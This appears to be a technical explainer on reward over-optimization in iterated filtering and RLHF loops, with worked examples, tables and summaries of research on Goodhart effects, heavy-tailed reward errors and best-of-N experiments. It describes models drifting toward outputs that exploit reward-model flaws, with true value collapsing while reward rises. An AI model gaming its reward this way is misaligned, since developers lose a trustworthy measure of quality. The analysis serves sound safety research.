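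Suppose that for 99.9% of the starting model's outputs, the reward equals the output's true value and follows a standard normal distribution. The other 0.1% have a true value of 0, but they contain some pattern that leads the reward model to score them at 5.

A fixed threshold of 1.0 holds the share of worthless samples at 0.63%, as with the high-scoring harmful outputs in the quantilizer example. The mean reward is 1.55 and the mean true value is 1.52 in every round.

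The top-20% filter multiplies the worthless share by five in each of the first four rounds, and true value eventually collapses.

| Round | Worthless share | Mean reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.24 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.06 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 62.5% | 4.44 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5.00 | 0.00 |

The reward rises throughout, but the true value peaks in round three and is back at its starting level by round five. The one warning sign in the reward is its gain of 1.38 in round four. With normal rewards and no flaw, that gain would be 0.49, less than in any earlier round.

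In the idealized case, the model would eventually recover. About one in 3.5 million of the starting model's outputs is ordinary and scores above 5. These outputs make up 0.09% of the total after round five, and their share then grows fivefold per round until they replace the worthless outputs in round ten. A real loop would probably never recover, because a first batch of 100,000 samples has a 97% chance of containing no such output.

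Repeated filtering can also leave the model worse than it started. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a reinforcement learning example with three possible outputs. Two are common, with probabilities of 49% each and true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4, but the highest reward. The better of the two common outputs has the higher reward, so the reward looks informative in ordinary samples. A top-20% filter would raise the third output's share to 10%, 50% and 100% in three rounds. Average acceptability would go from 0.74 to 0.85, then 0.65, then 0.40.

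### Badly placed thresholds

A fixed threshold of 4.5 would ruin the model in the first example in the first round, and later rounds would not repair it. Only three or four in a million of the starting model's outputs are ordinary outputs that reach that score, so 99.7% of the outputs that pass are worthless.

The fixed threshold also does worse than the top-20% filter when many flawed scores fall just above the threshold. Suppose 5% of outputs are worthless but score 1.2. With a threshold of 1.0, a quarter of the model's outputs are worthless in every round, and the mean true value stays at 1.15. The top-20% filter gives nearly the same result in round one. In round two its cut-off rises to about 1.73, which removes all the worthless outputs and raises the mean true value to 2.13.

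In the original example, the best fixed threshold is about 2.44. Raising the threshold helps as long as outputs at the threshold are worth less than the average output that passes. At 2.44 the two values are equal, and a higher threshold discards good outputs while keeping all the worthless ones. The threshold therefore limits the damage only if the developer sets it where the reward is still a good guide to true value, and the developer can't tell where that is from the reward alone.

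*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning method that looks for such a level. The developer first trains several models to maximize the reward and compares their scores with those of a trusted "gold" reward model. The developer then chooses the most cautious level from these runs and trains further models only up to that reward. A filter could use the same level as its threshold, but the developer would still need an independent measure of quality.

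### Light and heavy tails

Reward errors can be scattered across many outputs rather than come from a single bad pattern. Suppose half of the starting model's outputs are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The reward is the true value plus an error that varies randomly across outputs but is fixed for each output. A bad output passes a threshold of t if its error is at least t, while a good output passes if its error is at least t − 1.

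The table shows the share of passing outputs that are good, for three kinds of error. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1. The exponential error exceeds x with probability e^(−x), and the power-law error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x above 1.

| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 61% |
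| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 55% |

With the power-law error, a good output passes a threshold of 10 with probability 1/81 and a bad one with probability 1/100. An extreme reward is then almost entirely due to luck, so the selected outputs are hardly better than random ones. A top-20% filter would produce 70% good outputs in round one, 60% in round two and 54% in round three. A fixed threshold of 2 would keep the share of good outputs at 80%.

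An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reward's error is heavy-tailed and independent of true value, then under some technical conditions, the average true value of the samples that pass returns to where it started as the threshold rises. They also prove that if the error is independent but its tail falls faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, this average rises without limit.

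These theorems apply directly to idealized filtering, because both filters produce the starting model conditioned on a reward above some level. The rest of the paper covers reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where heavy-tailed error also lets a model reach an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the starting model and becoming barely more useful than it.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, find the same three patterns for best-of-N selection when true value is bounded. The average true value improves steadily with normal errors, plateaus with exponential tails, and eventually returns to its starting level with heavier tails. They study one-time selection without training, but repeated best-of-K with an exact fit gives the same outputs. After three rounds of best-of-4, equivalent to best-of-64, about half of the model's outputs come from the top 1% of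 the starting distribution by reward. The reward model's accuracy on the other 99% is therefore a poor guide to the quality of that half.

### Errors that depend on quality

In the example with worthless outputs, the error is never more than 5, so it is light-tailed. The true value still collapses because only worthless outputs have errors, so error and true value are not independent.

In another example, from Kwa and colleagues, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The reward is exact except for outputs with a true value between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. A very high reward then almost always belongs to one of these outputs with a large error, so the average true value of the outputs that pass the threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises. Gui and colleagues show that the result can be worse than random selection if the error varies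 most among the worst outputs. In one of their simulations, true value fell by 1.94 standard deviations between its peak and N = 512.

Dependence between the true value and the error is not always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze a true value and an error that are jointly normal and may be correlated. If the true value varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps raising the true value. They also construct a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the true value is lowest. With this error, strict selection drives the true value to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already distinguished this harmful outcome from one in which further optimization is merely useless.

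Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normal rewards to 16,000 texts from a Llama model, and a search for unusual high-scoring strings found none extreme enough to suggest a heavy tail. This is weak reassurance, since they also think the errors of real reward models probably depend on quality.

### Experiments with best-of-N selection

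Measuring over-optimization requires a true score for a very large number of outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgments by treating a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized language models against those proxies. As optimization increased, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection it followed

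R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and β was smaller for larger proxies. The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

The experiment involved no repeated training, but the formula suggests that in an exactly fitted best-of-K loop, the benefit would grow with the square root of the number of rounds and the harm in direct proportion to it, because the KL divergence grows by about ln K per round. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Repeated best-of-4 would pass that point between rounds five and six. If the formula still held, the score would be below its starting level by round 19.

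A more accurate proxy raises the peak gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then applied best-of-N selection with N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. The highest gold score across all values of N grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, though ln M did almost as well at 99.0%. A second method, which reweighted the same answers by their rewards, gave similar results.

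Their theory implies that the useful amount of KL divergence grows with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. A top-20% filter adds ln 5 nats per round, so one more useful round would take between 5 and 25 times as many comparisons, depending on which of their two bounds is more accurate. Collecting more data is therefore an inefficient way to make a long-running rank-based loop safe.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 existing reward models on five benchmarks where a program can check the answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-benchmark pairs, the top eighth of answers by reward were correct at least as often as average. All six exceptions involved the programming benchmark MBPP+. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest at N = 2 and 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. Three other models lowered accuracy as soon as N exceeded 1, the worst by 17.1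 points.

These results suggest that most current reward models can withstand moderate selection on such tasks. But results from 32 answers per prompt provide no evidence about stricter selection, which repeated best-of-4 reaches by round three.

### Experiments with reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained with PPO, although the formula was slightly different. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because PPO moved the model much further than best-of-n did for a similar gain.

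Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter model with PPO in four rounds and repeated most runs with eight random seeds. They retrained the reward model before each round on preferences from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that such retraining can itself reinforce errors.

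In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences, though most of the improvement had come by round three. The best results came from restarting each round from the original model and training the reward model on all the preferences collected so far. When each round started from the previous round's model instead, the model did not recover from earlier over-optimization, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety. A filtering loop that samples from its latest model runs a similar risk.

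A reward that levels off may provide some protection against a model exploiting errors in the reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a reward that the model generates itself. Accuracy eventually dropped suddenly when the model trained on the full set of mathematics problems, but not when it trained on the easiest third, even after three passes through the data. On the easy problems, the average reward quickly approached its maximum of 1 and settled around 0.9, which left the model little to gain from exploiting errors. Longer training on these problems might still have led to a drop. A fixed threshold also leaves little to gain once nearly every output passes.

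None of these experiments repeatedly filtered and fine-tuned a model. ReST did, and its reward kept rising after human ratings had peaked.

### The case for ranking

Unlike a rank-based filter, a fixed threshold needs a calibrated scale. To choose the best threshold in the worthless-output example, a developer would have to know that the reward becomes misleading above 2.44. This is hard to know before seeing outputs that score so high, and the number would differ for another reward model.

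Ranking also gives a weak model something to learn from in every round. At a threshold of 2.44, the developer would need about 120 draws from the starting model for each kept output. Three rounds of the top-20% filter take 15 draws and reach the same mean true value, 2.44.

The developer still has to stop the loop in time, because one extra round lowers the true value from 2.44 to 1.31. An extra round does less harm with a milder filter. Keeping the top half for seven rounds selects about as strictly as keeping the top 20% for three, but an eighth round lowers the true value only from 2.43 to 2.28.

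Checking a few outputs by hand after each round would help show when to stop. Under the top-20% filter, a reader who checks 20 random outputs has a 10% chance of seeing a worthless one after round one, 40% after round two and 93% after round three, just before the collapse. This works only if the reader can recognize a worthless output, which is harder when the outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly also look good to people.
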